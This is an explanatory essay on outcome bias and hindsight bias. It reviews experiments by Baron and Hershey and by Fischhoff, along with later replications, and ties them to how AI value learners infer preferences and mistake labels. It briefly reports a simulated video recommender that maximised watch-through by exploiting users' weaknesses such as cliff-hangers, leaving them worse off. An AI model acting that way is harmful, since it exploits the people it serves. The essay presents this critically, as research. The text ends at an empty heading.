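# Outcome bias and hindsight bias in judging whether someone else's choice was a mistake

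## Decisions, outcomes and the use of mistake labels

Outcome bias and hindsight bias are two errors that people make when they judge a decision after learning how it turned out. Outcome bias distorts their rating of the decision, and hindsight bias distorts their estimate of how foreseeable the result was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave university students the case of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Chest pain has forced him to give up work he enjoyed, and it interferes with travel and recreation. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have the operation die from it. He accepts, and the operation fails and he dies. Knowing this result makes it difficult to judge whether his choice was a mistake.

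The figures he had give little reason to call his choice to have the operation a mistake. Without it, he could expect about ten more years, in pain. With it, he could expect an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years, probably without the pain, even if the life expectancy of 70 applies only to patients who survive the surgery. A man who cared above all about being alive next month might reasonably refuse, so the judgment also depends on his aims. His death is not evidence either way, because he already knew that about one patient in twelve dies from the operation.

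Decision quality is how good a choice was given the chooser's information and aims at the time, regardless of what happened next. The chooser is the person who made the decision, and the evaluator is the third party who judges it afterwards. Decision analysts regard the distinction between decision quality and outcome as elementary. One of them, Ward Edwards, wrote in 1984 that a verdict on a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

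### The two biases

Outcome bias occurs when a decision's result changes how people rate the decision, even though the result gives them no further information about its quality. Sometimes a result does provide such information. An evaluator who does not know what a surgeon saw on the scans may reasonably take a patient's death as a hint that the scans looked bad. Baron and Hershey use the term "actor information" for what the chooser knew and the evaluator does not. To isolate the bias, they gave their readers everything relevant that the chooser knew, and the outcome still affected the ratings. When a physician decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, students rated the decision 0.85 on a scale from −3 to 3 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) replicated the effect in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

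Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once the result is known, how probable or foreseeable it was beforehand. The classic demonstration is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and asked how probable each of four endings had been in the light of that account. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those whose account had one more sentence, reporting a British victory, gave it 57.2%. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful later attempt to repeat the experiment and two failures.

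The two biases can occur together, but they work differently. After a patient dies, an evaluator with hindsight bias concludes that the risk must have been obvious and well above 8%. An evaluator with outcome bias accepts the 8% figure but still rates the decision lower because the patient died.

### Planner and reward

Whether the man chose badly matters to courts, hospitals and families, and to anyone who builds a value learner, an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour and statements. If he chose well by his own standards, his choice is evidence that he would accept an 8% risk of death in exchange for five more years of life and an end to the pain. If his choice was a mistake, it isn't evidence of that preference and may even suggest the opposite one.

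A system that gets this wrong can end up serving people's errors. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) illustrates this with a simulated video recommender whose users have tastes but also weaknesses for devices such as cliff-hangers. One version had information about both and picked whatever the user was most likely to watch to the end. It succeeded about 77% of the time but left users worse off than if they had done something else (an average reward of about −2.4, where doing something else counts as 0). Another version picked the video each user would actually prefer. It succeeded only about 46% of the time, but the average reward was about +3. Someone who assumed that people want whatever they watch would have chosen the first version.

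Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual way to infer what people want from their behaviour. An algorithm searches for the reward function that best explains what a person does, given an assumption about how well people pursue their rewards. Many versions assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their errors are random, which is called noisy rationality. But people also make systematic errors. If someone makes the same error every time, an algorithm that assumes random errors will infer that the person wants the result.

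Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the algorithm cannot learn both a person's wants and their errors from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward and a planner. The reward, R, represents what the person wants, and is a function that gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, represents how the person turns those wants into actions, including all their biases and blind spots. It turns a reward into a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π.

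Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner p produces π when given R. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives, so that p(R) = π for every R. So even a value learner with complete information about what a person would do in every possible situation could not rule out any reward from that information alone. This matters in practice because the learner has to act on some guess. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

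The patient can accept or decline surgery, and he accepts. Let R give 1 to surgery and 0 to declining, and let p be the planner that takes the action with the highest reward. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p takes the action with the lowest reward. Applying −p to −R also gives surgery, because the two minus signs cancel and −p(−R) = p(R).

| Planner | Reward for surgery | Reward for declining | Predicted choice | Loss against his best action |
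|---|---|---|---|---|
| p: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Surgery | 0 |
| −p: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Surgery | 1 |
| Accepts surgery whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Surgery | 0 |

In the first row, the man wants surgery and gets it. In the second, he wants to avoid surgery but reliably does the opposite of what he wants. In the third, he wants nothing in particular. All three rows predict his choice perfectly, and the first two would also give the same predictions for any other choices he made. The rows differ in the last column, which records whether accepting surgery was a mistake.

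Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the second row, perverse as it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this remedy with the most general measure of simplicity they knew, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Changing (p, R) to (−p, −R) adds only a couple of minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. Empty explanations like the third row are even simpler, since a program that already contains the man's behaviour needs hardly anything more to add "and he would do this whatever he wanted". A sensible account of a real person is probably much longer. It would have to cover anchoring, for instance, the tendency of an irrelevant number (in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers) to shift what people will pay for something, and it would have to specify why the effect seems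 to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but do not prove it, and they state it as a conjecture. The results about simplicity also assume a programming language in which operations like adding a minus sign are short, though that is a mild condition.

We can usually work out what other people want by watching them for longer. Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants* (2018) argues that this works because we already assume they are built much like other people. In its example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a game of poker. She may want money and expect to win, or she may want Bob and expect to flatter him by losing. One hand cannot show which. It would help to see how she responds when he flirts, what she confesses to her friends, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. But a possible agent who wants love could act exactly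 as a lover of money would in all of these situations. No observation of her behaviour could rule her out. We exclude her because she does not fit our idea of a human being.

I think the theorem limits what observation alone can establish, but gives no reason to doubt that people want things or that others can often tell what they want.

### Shared verdicts as labels

Armstrong calls the extra premise a normative assumption. *Normative assumptions* (2017) uses the term for any assumption that favours one pair of planner and reward over another when both pairs lead to the same policy. Observing the person cannot supply such an assumption, because both pairs lead to the same behaviour. The assumption also partly defines what counts as the person's reward.

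People call each other irrational all the time, and they often agree on who is. Almost everyone, for example, sees anchoring as a bias rather than as a sign that people truly value paying prices close to a number they have just heard. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. If observers still agree on who is being irrational, they must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation or from a preference for simplicity.

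The same source lists several limits to this agreement. American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to some well-known puzzles of choice, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey can also change what people report about their own values. So people share some assumptions but not all, and they probably agree most about the most obvious errors.

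One approach is to write assumptions about errors into the learner by hand. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for AI systems playing repeated games. Its method fits preferences and errors together, assuming that errors take certain forms: imprecise choice, a habit of repeating moves, looking only one step ahead, and occasional lapses. This gets around the theorem by restricting the planners under consideration, but an error of some other form may be mistaken for a preference.

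The alternative is for people to point out errors and for the learner to generalise from them. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a small set of labelled data with entries such as "the anchoring bias, as illustrated in this scenario, is a bias". Gorman and Armstrong argue that values cannot be learned unsupervised, from raw behaviour, and that the learning must be at least semi-supervised, with the labelled examples acting as the normative assumptions. Other normative assumptions are possible, such as trusting people's expressions of regret, but verdicts on choices are attractive because people produce them constantly. From here on, a mistake label means a recorded verdict on whether a given choice was an error by the chooser's own standards.

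Labeling the patient's choice "not a mistake" rules out the second row of the table but not the third, in which nothing he does can be a mistake because nothing matters to him. Labeling even one other choice in his life a "mistake" would rule out the third row too, along with every account on which he is perfectly rational.

Nobody could label every choice, so the proposal depends on how well a learner can generalise from a few labels. Armstrong gives a hopeful scenario and a gloomy one. In the hopeful one, the labels teach the learner roughly what a preference and a bias are, and it can then learn from everything people have written on the subject, from psychology papers to novels. Without the labels, this text is just more behaviour, which a learner could explain as rational people writing whatever suits their purposes. In the gloomy scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases do not form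 three separate categories. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias. The learner then fits the examples it has and makes mistakes on cases the labels don't cover. Making it more intelligent would not help, just as a brilliant image classifier fails if the labels on its training pictures are wrong or too few. Armstrong offers no experiment to decide between the two scenarios.

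A reader of the poker post raised a more basic worry by asking where the data for a model of mistakes would come from, since any such data is itself human behaviour, which the theorem already covers. This applies to labels too. Saying "that was a mistake" is also human behaviour, and it becomes evidence about someone's reward only because the designers have decided to trust it. They therefore need to know what they are trusting it to indicate.

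A mistake label has to reflect the information the chooser had. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a person who smokes only because of a false belief that smoking has negligible effects on health. The smoker chose sensibly given that belief, which was the actual error, though an evaluator who knows the risks will be tempted to label the choice a mistake. A learner that overlooks this may conclude that the smoker cares little about health or, if it takes the label at face value, that the smoker is bad at acting on preferences. The paper leaves open whether an AI system should then help such a person to smoke, but that question can arise only if the learner distinguishes beliefs from wants.

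Whether a choice was a mistake also depends on the chooser's aims. A patient who wants above all to be alive for a daughter's wedding next month is not making a mistake by refusing bypass surgery, even if it offers five extra years. An evaluator who highly values those years may think the refusal foolish, but calling it a mistake applies the evaluator's values instead of the patient's.

Once the action, the information and the aims are fixed, nothing else should move the label. Write L for the label, a for the action, I for the chooser's information, G for the chooser's aims and o for the outcome. The requirement is that

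P(L | a, I, G, o) = P(L | a, I, G).

If two men with the same heart condition, the same information and the same hopes both accept an operation, their choices should receive the same label, even if only one of them survives. A label is contaminated if it depends on the outcome or on information the chooser lacked. A value learner that relies on contaminated labels may infer that the two men wanted different things.

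## Ratings of a decision change with its outcome

To measure outcome bias, an experimenter has to make the outcome depend on luck. Baron and Hershey did this by writing every decision as a gamble with stated odds. They then subtracted the average rating of decisions that turned out badly from the average rating of the same decisions when they turned out well. The difference would be zero if evaluators judged only the quality of the decision.

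### The five experiments of 1988

In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions, including the bypass operation. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) through 0 (no better or worse than the opposite) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The questionnaire included a reminder to rate the decision itself, "the quality of thinking that went into it". Seven decisions appeared twice, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one, with the two versions placed as far apart in the list as possible. On average, students rated the same decision 0.70 points higher when it turned out well. The difference was 0.80 when a physician had made the decision and 0.48 when the patient had.

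Students rated the two versions equally in 46% of the 140 pairs, rated the one with the better outcome higher in 44%, and rated it lower in 9%. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The design therefore probably understates the effect on evaluators who see only one outcome, as is usual outside a laboratory.

In the second experiment, 41 students rated decisions on a finer scale, from −30 to 30. They rated surgical decisions between four and five points higher after a success, and decisions about diagnostic tests 3.5 points higher.

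Real medical decisions are rarely this simple, so students may have imagined extra facts that the physician must have known. Baron and Hershey therefore used choices about money in their third experiment. Forty students rated people who had chosen between two prizes, with a fair roulette wheel settling anything left to chance. In one case, a man can have $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and he will learn the gamble's result whether he takes it or not. He could not have known anything that would help him predict where the wheel would stop. Students still rated the riskier choice 9.9 points higher when it won than when it lost, a difference of about a sixth of the scale.

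| Options | Took the riskier option and won | Took the riskier option and lost | Took the safer option; the riskier one would have lost | Took the safer option; the riskier one would have won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200, or an 80% chance of $300 | 7.5 | −6.5 | 15.1 | 9.3 |
| A 25% chance of $200, or a 20% chance of $300 | 12.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| $100, or a 50% chance of $200 | 3.0 | −8.9 | 18.1 | 12.4 |
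| $20, or a 10% chance of $200 | 2.1 | −4.2 | 14.6 | 8.7 |

The last two columns are more surprising, because the chooser receives the same amount in both, such as a certain $200. Yet students rated the choice of the certain amount about five points higher when the rejected option would have paid nothing than when it would have won. Baron and Hershey connect this with regret theory, which holds that people compare what they got with what the other choice would have brought them in the same circumstances. Evaluators seem to make that comparison for the chooser. They seldom can in medicine, since nobody knows how a patient would have fared without the operation, but anyone judging an investor can look up the price of the shares the investor did not buy.

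The fourth experiment tested whether the outcome also changes expectations of the chooser. 29 students rated each decision and predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was the middle of the profession. They learned that the physician only made the decision and that hospital staff, whom the physician had no say in choosing, carried it out. In a pilot version without this explanation, students had mentioned surgical skill as a reason for considering the outcome. Even with the explanation, students rated the physician slightly more competent after a good outcome, by 3.4 points. Students whose ratings of the decisions changed most with the outcome also tended to change their predictions most (a correlation of 0.85).

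In their fifth experiment, Baron and Hershey showed each of 111 students only one outcome, and designed the case so that the chooser who lost had decided better than the one who won. The students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other had an unknown mixture. The classmate drew from one deck and then from the other, and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after reading this, the students said how much they would pay, or want to be paid, to let the classmate make the next two choices.

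Suppose the classmate starts with the mystery deck and draws a red card, which is evidence that the deck contains many red cards. If every mixture was equally likely at first, the chance of red on the next draw has risen from a half to about two-thirds, so the classmate should stay with the mystery deck. After a black card, the classmate should switch. The classmate switches in both versions, which is a mistake after a win but correct after a loss. Students who followed this reasoning would have trusted the loser more.

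The students trusted a classmate who won more than one who lost. When the mystery deck came first, 13 of the 29 students who read about a win became more willing to hand over the choice, and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about a loss, three became more willing and 12 less. The pattern was the same but weaker when the ordinary deck came first. Five of the 27 who read about a win became more willing and none less, while two of the 26 who read about a loss became more willing and eight less. As in the first experiment, many students did not change their answers.

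### Larger samples

Aiyer and colleagues repeated the heart operation experiment with 692 people recruited online. Each person read one version, in which either the patient or his physician made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. On the scale from −3 to 3, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. They rated the patient's own decision 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a failure. The ratings of physicians and patients were therefore almost identical after a success, but the physician's was lower after a failure. The effect of the outcome, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation), was 1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients. Psychologists conventionally call a d above 0.8 large.

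The average rating after a failure was still above zero, so the typical evaluator still thought the operation was a reasonable choice. But people disagreed much more after a failure, with the standard deviation for the physician's decision rising from 0.84 to 1.55. Some evaluators apparently ignored the outcome, while others changed their verdict completely. Two people labelling the same failed operation would therefore be more likely to disagree about whether it was a mistake.

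These effects are larger than those of 1988, when the corresponding values of d were 0.53 and 0.21. The figures are hard to compare, because the students in the original experiment rated both versions of each decision. The newer study may also have enlarged the effect by requiring people to answer four questions about the case correctly before giving a rating, including whether the operation had succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn attention to the outcome or suggested that the researchers expected people to use it.

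The largest sample comes from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a survey in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions, including one about the physician who decides on the bypass operation. Those who read that the operation succeeded rated the decision 1.66 on average, and those who read that the patient died rated it 0.88. When the same people answered the same question about four weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

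The operation's risk of death also differed between the two versions, at 8% in the successful case and 2% in the failed one. At a 2% risk the man can expect an average of 0.98 × 15 = 14.7 more years, compared with the 13.8 calculated earlier for an 8% risk. The physician whose patient died had therefore made the better decision but received the lower rating. This makes the result stronger than a comparison at equal risk, since the difference in risk should have pushed the ratings the other way. The size of the effect at equal risk is unknown, because nobody in the survey read about a failure at 8% or a success at 2%.

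Toubia and colleagues also had a language model answer as each participant would, using that person's other answers. These simulated participants approved of the operation whatever its outcome. This may be because the model was more inclined than people are to approve of medical treatment, rather than because it separated the decision from its result. When asked about a vaccine that itself carried a 5% risk of death, only 4% of the simulated participants refused it, compared with about 45% of the real ones.

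### Whether people think outcomes should count

Students who said that outcomes should not affect their ratings still showed the bias in two of Baron and Hershey's experiments, though some evaluators might see nothing wrong with letting outcomes affect their ratings. In the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they ought to take outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. In the fourth, 29 of 33 students said that the outcome should not affect their rating of the decision, and the analysis included only those 29.

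Evaluators were also poor judges of whether they had let the outcome affect their ratings. Four of the eight students in the first experiment said that they had not taken the outcome into account, but their ratings for good and bad outcomes differed by 0.43, 0.29, 1.43 and 0.71, an average of about 0.7, the same as for the whole group. Someone collecting mistake labels could not identify those unaffected by the outcome by asking evaluators whether they had ignored it.

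The replication found nearly the opposite opinion about whether people should consider outcomes when judging a decision. Aiyer and colleagues asked this on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the average was above 4 in every group. Only 44 people, about 6%, answered 1 or 2. (One sentence in the article's discussion mistakenly describes these 44 as the people who thought outcomes important.) Even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), a d of 0.64. Because this group was so small, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.

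The difference between the two studies may come from what participants had done just before they were asked. The students in the 1988 study had worked through pairs of cases that were identical except for the result, which makes it easier to see that the result is irrelevant. Several said they had not thought about the matter until the questions at the end. The people in the replication had read one case, confirmed its outcome and rated the decision. Answering "no" might then have meant admitting that their own rating was wrong. The samples also came from different populations, and neither study can separate these explanations.

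In the replication, people who had read about a success thought it was slightly more important to consider outcomes (4.44) than people who had read about a failure did (4.20).

When people who believe outcomes shouldn't count change their ratings because of the outcome, they make an error by their own standards. For the majority in the replication, the shift may partly reflect a different idea of what makes a decision good. In either case, the outcome distorts labels based on these ratings. But evaluators who think outcomes should count have no reason to correct themselves when told that the outcome affected their ratings.

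### Possible causes

Baron and Hershey thought the main cause was that people apply a useful rule too widely. Bad results often follow from bad decisions, so an evaluator who knows little else can reasonably start by assuming that a bad result came from a bad decision. People may learn this as a rigid rule, perhaps by seeing others punished for bad luck, and keep using it even when they know everything the chooser knew. Some students who defended using outcomes gave roughly this reason. None of the five experiments tested this explanation directly, for example by comparing people who had learned to rely on the rule with people who had not.

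Evaluators may also disbelieve what the experimenter tells them. They may suspect that the physician knew more than the description states, or hindsight bias may raise their estimate of the risk. The results for money gambles suggest that this is not the main explanation. The odds of a roulette wheel are much harder to doubt than the odds of an operation, yet the effect was about twice as large for the gambles as for the medical decisions that students rated on the same scale.

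The outcome may also draw attention to some arguments at the expense of others. After a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death stands out as an argument against operating, although it was just as strong an argument beforehand. If outcomes work this way, reasons in favour of a decision should seem more important after it succeeds. Baron and Hershey tested this in their second and third experiments by having students rate the importance of reasons for and against each choice. The predicted shift appeared when physicians decided on surgery, but not when patients did, and not for decisions about tests. It also appeared for gambles that people took, but not for gambles they turned down. Ratings of the decisions themselves shifted in all these cases, so attention can explain only part of the effect. Baron and Hershey could not explain why the importance ratings shifted in some cases and not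 in others.

The written explanations in the replication also fit this account. Some people objected to the physician's decision on ethical grounds, mostly because they thought the patient should have made it. That objection is equally valid whether or not the patient survives, but 29 of the 175 people who read about the failed operation raised ethical concerns, compared with 16 of the 177 who read about the successful one. These numbers are small, and Aiyer and colleagues did not set out to test this difference.

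A few students treated luck as a lasting quality of a person. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". This belief would explain why evaluators expected lucky physicians to be more competent and preferred to let lucky classmates choose for them, but there is little evidence that the belief was common. In the card experiment, many students wrote that everything had been luck. Among those whose willingness to let a classmate choose for them changed with the result, only one gave the result as a reason.

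Aiyer and colleagues also examined whether outcomes change people's idea of what is normal. They asked participants whether most people in the same situation would go ahead with the operation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 4.04 after a success and 3.78 after a failure, and the researchers estimate that this belief explains about 15% of the outcome bias. They had not planned this analysis, and they asked the question after participants had rated the decision, so someone who had already condemned the operation may have concluded that few others would choose it. They found no sign that the bias came from holding choosers more responsible for bad results, as participants assigned more responsibility after a success than after a failure.

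### Whether failure lowers ratings or success raises them

None of these studies included evaluators who did not know the outcome, so a difference of 0.70 between success and failure could mean that evaluators punish bad luck, reward good luck, or both. If only failures distorted ratings, anyone using the verdicts as labels could safely use those for decisions that turned out well.

Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues (2019), in *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, added a condition with no outcome. They gave 46 parents of young children four stories, about car sickness, starting school, recreational sport and vaccination, in which another couple goes against an authority's advice about their child. Each parent rated every decision three times over two sessions a week apart, with a good outcome, a bad outcome and no outcome. On a scale from 1 (the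 worst possible decision) to 7 (the best possible), the overall averages were 2.58 after a bad outcome, 3.44 with no outcome and 4.19 after a good one. Bad outcomes therefore lowered the average rating about as much as good outcomes raised it.

The stories differed, however. In the table, the middle column follows from the differences that Damnjanović and colleagues report.

| Decision | Bad outcome | No outcome | Good outcome | Fall after failure | Rise after success |
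|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car sickness | 3.00 | 4.39 | 4.83 | 1.39 | 0.44 |
| Starting school | 3.22 | 4.37 | 5.00 | 1.15 | 0.63 |
| Recreational sport | 2.85 | 3.61 | 5.20 | 0.76 | 1.59 |
| Vaccination | 1.26 | 1.37 | 1.76 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The researchers had expected failure to have the stronger effect, because people generally react more to losses than to equal gains. It did for car sickness and school, where the rise after a success was too small to rule out chance. For sport, success had about twice the effect of failure. For vaccination, a bad outcome made no measurable difference, while a good one raised the rating slightly. The parents already thought refusing the vaccine was a terrible decision, and their rating of 1.37 could hardly go lower on a scale that stops at 1.

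The sample was small, and Damnjanović and colleagues do not describe fixing the probabilities as Baron and Hershey did. Some of the change in ratings may therefore reflect reasonable conclusions about how risky each choice had been. Still, the results do not support the idea that only failure biases evaluators.

One case from 1988 has a correct answer that can serve as a baseline. A physician must choose between two tests to find out which of two equally likely diseases a patient has. The first test is better at detecting the disease that surgery always cures, and the second is better at detecting the one that surgery cures a third of the time. The chance of a cure is ½ × (0.92 + 0.80/3) with the first test and ½ × (0.86 + 0.98/3) with the second. Both come to about 59%, so the choice of the first test deserves a rating of exactly 0. Students rated it −0.07 or −0.22 after a cure, depending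 on which disease the test had indicated, and −1.30 or −1.35 after a failure. The ratings were close to correct after a cure but more than a point too low after a failure. This suggests that most of the bias in this case came from learning of a failure, although students who did not know the outcome might also have misjudged the tests.

### Reversals

Sometimes people rate a decision worse when its result is better. Boles and Messick (1995), in *A reverse outcome bias*, studied gambles whose results look good by one comparison and bad by another. For example, someone who wins a small prize is better off than before, but worse off than if they had chosen an option that would have paid more. In two experiments, evaluators under some conditions thought that winners had made poorer decisions than losers who had made the same choice. Evaluators were more likely to judge a result against the alternative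 when another choice would certainly have led to that alternative, or when another person received it.

This fits the last two columns of the table of gambles, where ratings depended on money that the chooser could no longer collect after choosing. In both studies, evaluators seem to compare the outcome with some alternative, and which alternative they use can matter more than whether the chooser gained or lost. Correcting a set of labels by adding a fixed amount for every decision that ended badly would therefore be unsafe.

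### Limits of short written cases

Baron and Hershey chose the 8% risk after a pilot study because it made the decision look difficult. Outcomes may matter most when the other reasons are nearly balanced, and less when a decision is plainly good or bad. The parents' verdict on refusing a vaccine suggests this, although the scale left no room for a further fall. But a 2% risk makes the choice to operate much easier, and participants in the 2025 survey still rated the decision lower when the patient died. It remains uncertain how much outcomes distort verdicts on obvious errors, which people are most likely to agree on.

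Results for single cases can also be unstable. In the second experiment of 1988, students rated a physician's decision not to test a woman for cancer 8.3 points lower if she turned out to have the disease. When new students judged the same case in the fourth experiment, the difference was only half a point. The general effect is well supported because it appears across many cases and several samples, but its size in any one of the small experiments deserves little weight.

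The two large modern samples avoid that problem, but both used the story of the 55-year-old man with chest pain, so they are strong evidence about how people judge his operation and weaker evidence about how they judge decisions in general. The evaluators read a few sentences, knew the exact odds, and lost nothing if they judged badly. People who judge real decisions usually know more about the chooser and less about the odds, and they may have to defend their verdict to others. Any of these differences could make the effect larger or smaller than it was in these studies.

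## Knowing the outcome changes what seems to have been foreseeable

Baron and Hershey told evaluators the odds of each decision so that the outcome could not change their view of the risk. Outside an experiment, evaluators usually have to estimate the risk themselves after learning what happened, so the outcome can also affect their verdict through hindsight bias.

### Fischhoff's three experiments

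The war with the Gurkas was one of four events that Fischhoff used in 1975. The others were a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and the cases of two people in psychotherapy, Mrs Dewar and George. Students in Israel read a description of an event, about 150 words long. For each event, one group read no ending and four other groups each read a different ending presented as fact, so three of the four received a false report. All the students then assigned probabilities to the four possible endings, adding up to 100%.

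Fischhoff tested two of the events twice, with different students, which allowed 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who believed that an ending had happened gave it a higher average probability than students who knew no ending. This was true of false endings as well as real ones. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. The British victory had the largest increase, so that example exaggerates the usual effect. On average, telling students that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it.

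A higher estimate can be justified. Fischhoff imagines someone who knows of four earlier wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkas won. After learning that the Gurkas won again, that person can reasonably put the probability of a Gurka victory above 50%. The error is believing that the higher figure was available beforehand. To test for this error, Fischhoff gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Another 94 had to guess the answers of students at other universities who did not know the ending. The second task is close to that of an evaluator, who has to work out how things looked to someone else.

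| What students who knew an ending estimated | Comparisons in which they rated it as more probable | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| How probable the ending was | 24 of 24 | 10.8 points |
| What they would have said without knowing it | 13 of 16 | 9.2 points |
| What students who did not know it had said | 14 of 16 | 8.7 points |

Telling students to disregard the ending made so little difference that chance could explain it, though results varied by story. Students who tried to ignore a British victory over the Gurkas gave it a probability of 29.8%, almost the same as the 29.4% from students who knew no ending. In George's case, the reported ending's estimated probability rose by 9 to 18 points. Fischhoff could find no explanation for the weak Gurka result except sampling error.

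Students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" received an average rating of 5.78 from students who had read of a British victory, 4.11 from those who had read of a Gurka victory and 4.28 from those who knew no ending. Students who were trying to ignore the British victory believed they would have seen the importance of this fact anyway. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

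### Replications and average size

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) closely repeated the experiment in which students tried to answer as if they did not know the ending. They found the bias again among 890 participants, with an average d of 0.60 according to FORRT. They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on how people judge the results of scientific studies. FORRT's database entry for that experiment, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, gives 608 participants and an average d of 0.40.

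The two failed replications in the database are more recent, and both also looked at symptoms of depression. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, registered their plan before collecting data and concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Blank and colleagues (2026), who have studied the bias for many years, have also raised doubts. They tested the idea that scientists who register their predictions in advance are less prone to hindsight bias about their results, and found no support for it. In a passage that Rubin quotes in a blog post, they say researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

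Two meta-analyses give a better idea of the typical size of the effect than any single experiment. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more probable. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. The two results nearly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size. If estimates follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who does not, compared with Fischhoff's figure of slightly over 70%.

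The average effect on verdicts about people may be smaller still. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that "almanac" questions, such as the distance between two cities, can produce an unusually large bias, and people judging decisions rarely face such questions. The evidence supports a modest average effect that depends heavily on the material, which is not enough to assume that every evaluator who knows an outcome has misjudged the risk.

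### Misremembering, inevitability and foreseeability

Studies of hindsight bias have measured several different errors under that name. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish misremembering what one predicted ("I said it would happen"), believing the result was inevitable ("It had to happen") and believing that one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen").

Researchers measure misremembering by collecting forecasts before an event and later asking people to recall them. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth did this when President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Beforehand, students estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. When asked to recall their estimates two weeks to six months after the trips, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened and underestimated those for events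 they believed had not. This error matters only for evaluators who were there at the time, such as a colleague who had advised on the operation, because someone who first hears of a case when it is over has no forecast to misremember.

Any evaluator may see the result as inevitable, but this does not always count against the person who made the choice. If a patient's death seems to have been the inevitable result of an operation, choosing to operate looks foolish. But if the patient seems to have been doomed with or without surgery, there is less reason to condemn the choice, because it hardly mattered.

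Foreseeability is the component of hindsight bias that bears most directly on whether a choice was a mistake. Roese and Vohs define it as a belief about one's own powers of prediction, so an evaluator must still get from "I would have seen it coming" to "the chooser should have seen it coming". Fischhoff's students seem to have taken that step easily. The probabilities they attributed to other students were close to their own, differing by an average of 3.5 points when nobody knew the ending and 5.1 points when they had been told an ending and were trying to ignore it. People apparently judge what others could foresee by asking what they would have foreseen themselves, so an evaluator who overestimates their own foresight will also overestimate the chooser's.

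The chooser and the evaluator may sincerely disagree about what was foreseeable. Some studies have found less hindsight bias after bad results than after good ones, while others have found more. Roese and Vohs suggest that the difference depends on who had control. People who had control over a bad result, such as a setback at work, protect themselves by saying that they could never have seen it coming. Bystanders do not need that excuse and can enjoy feeling that they knew all along. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the Israeli election of 1999, for example, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. If this explanation is right, evaluators are prone to hindsight bias because they are bystanders.

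The three components overlap. Roese and Vohs cite experiments that partly separated them but describe the evidence as sparse.

### How the shift may arise

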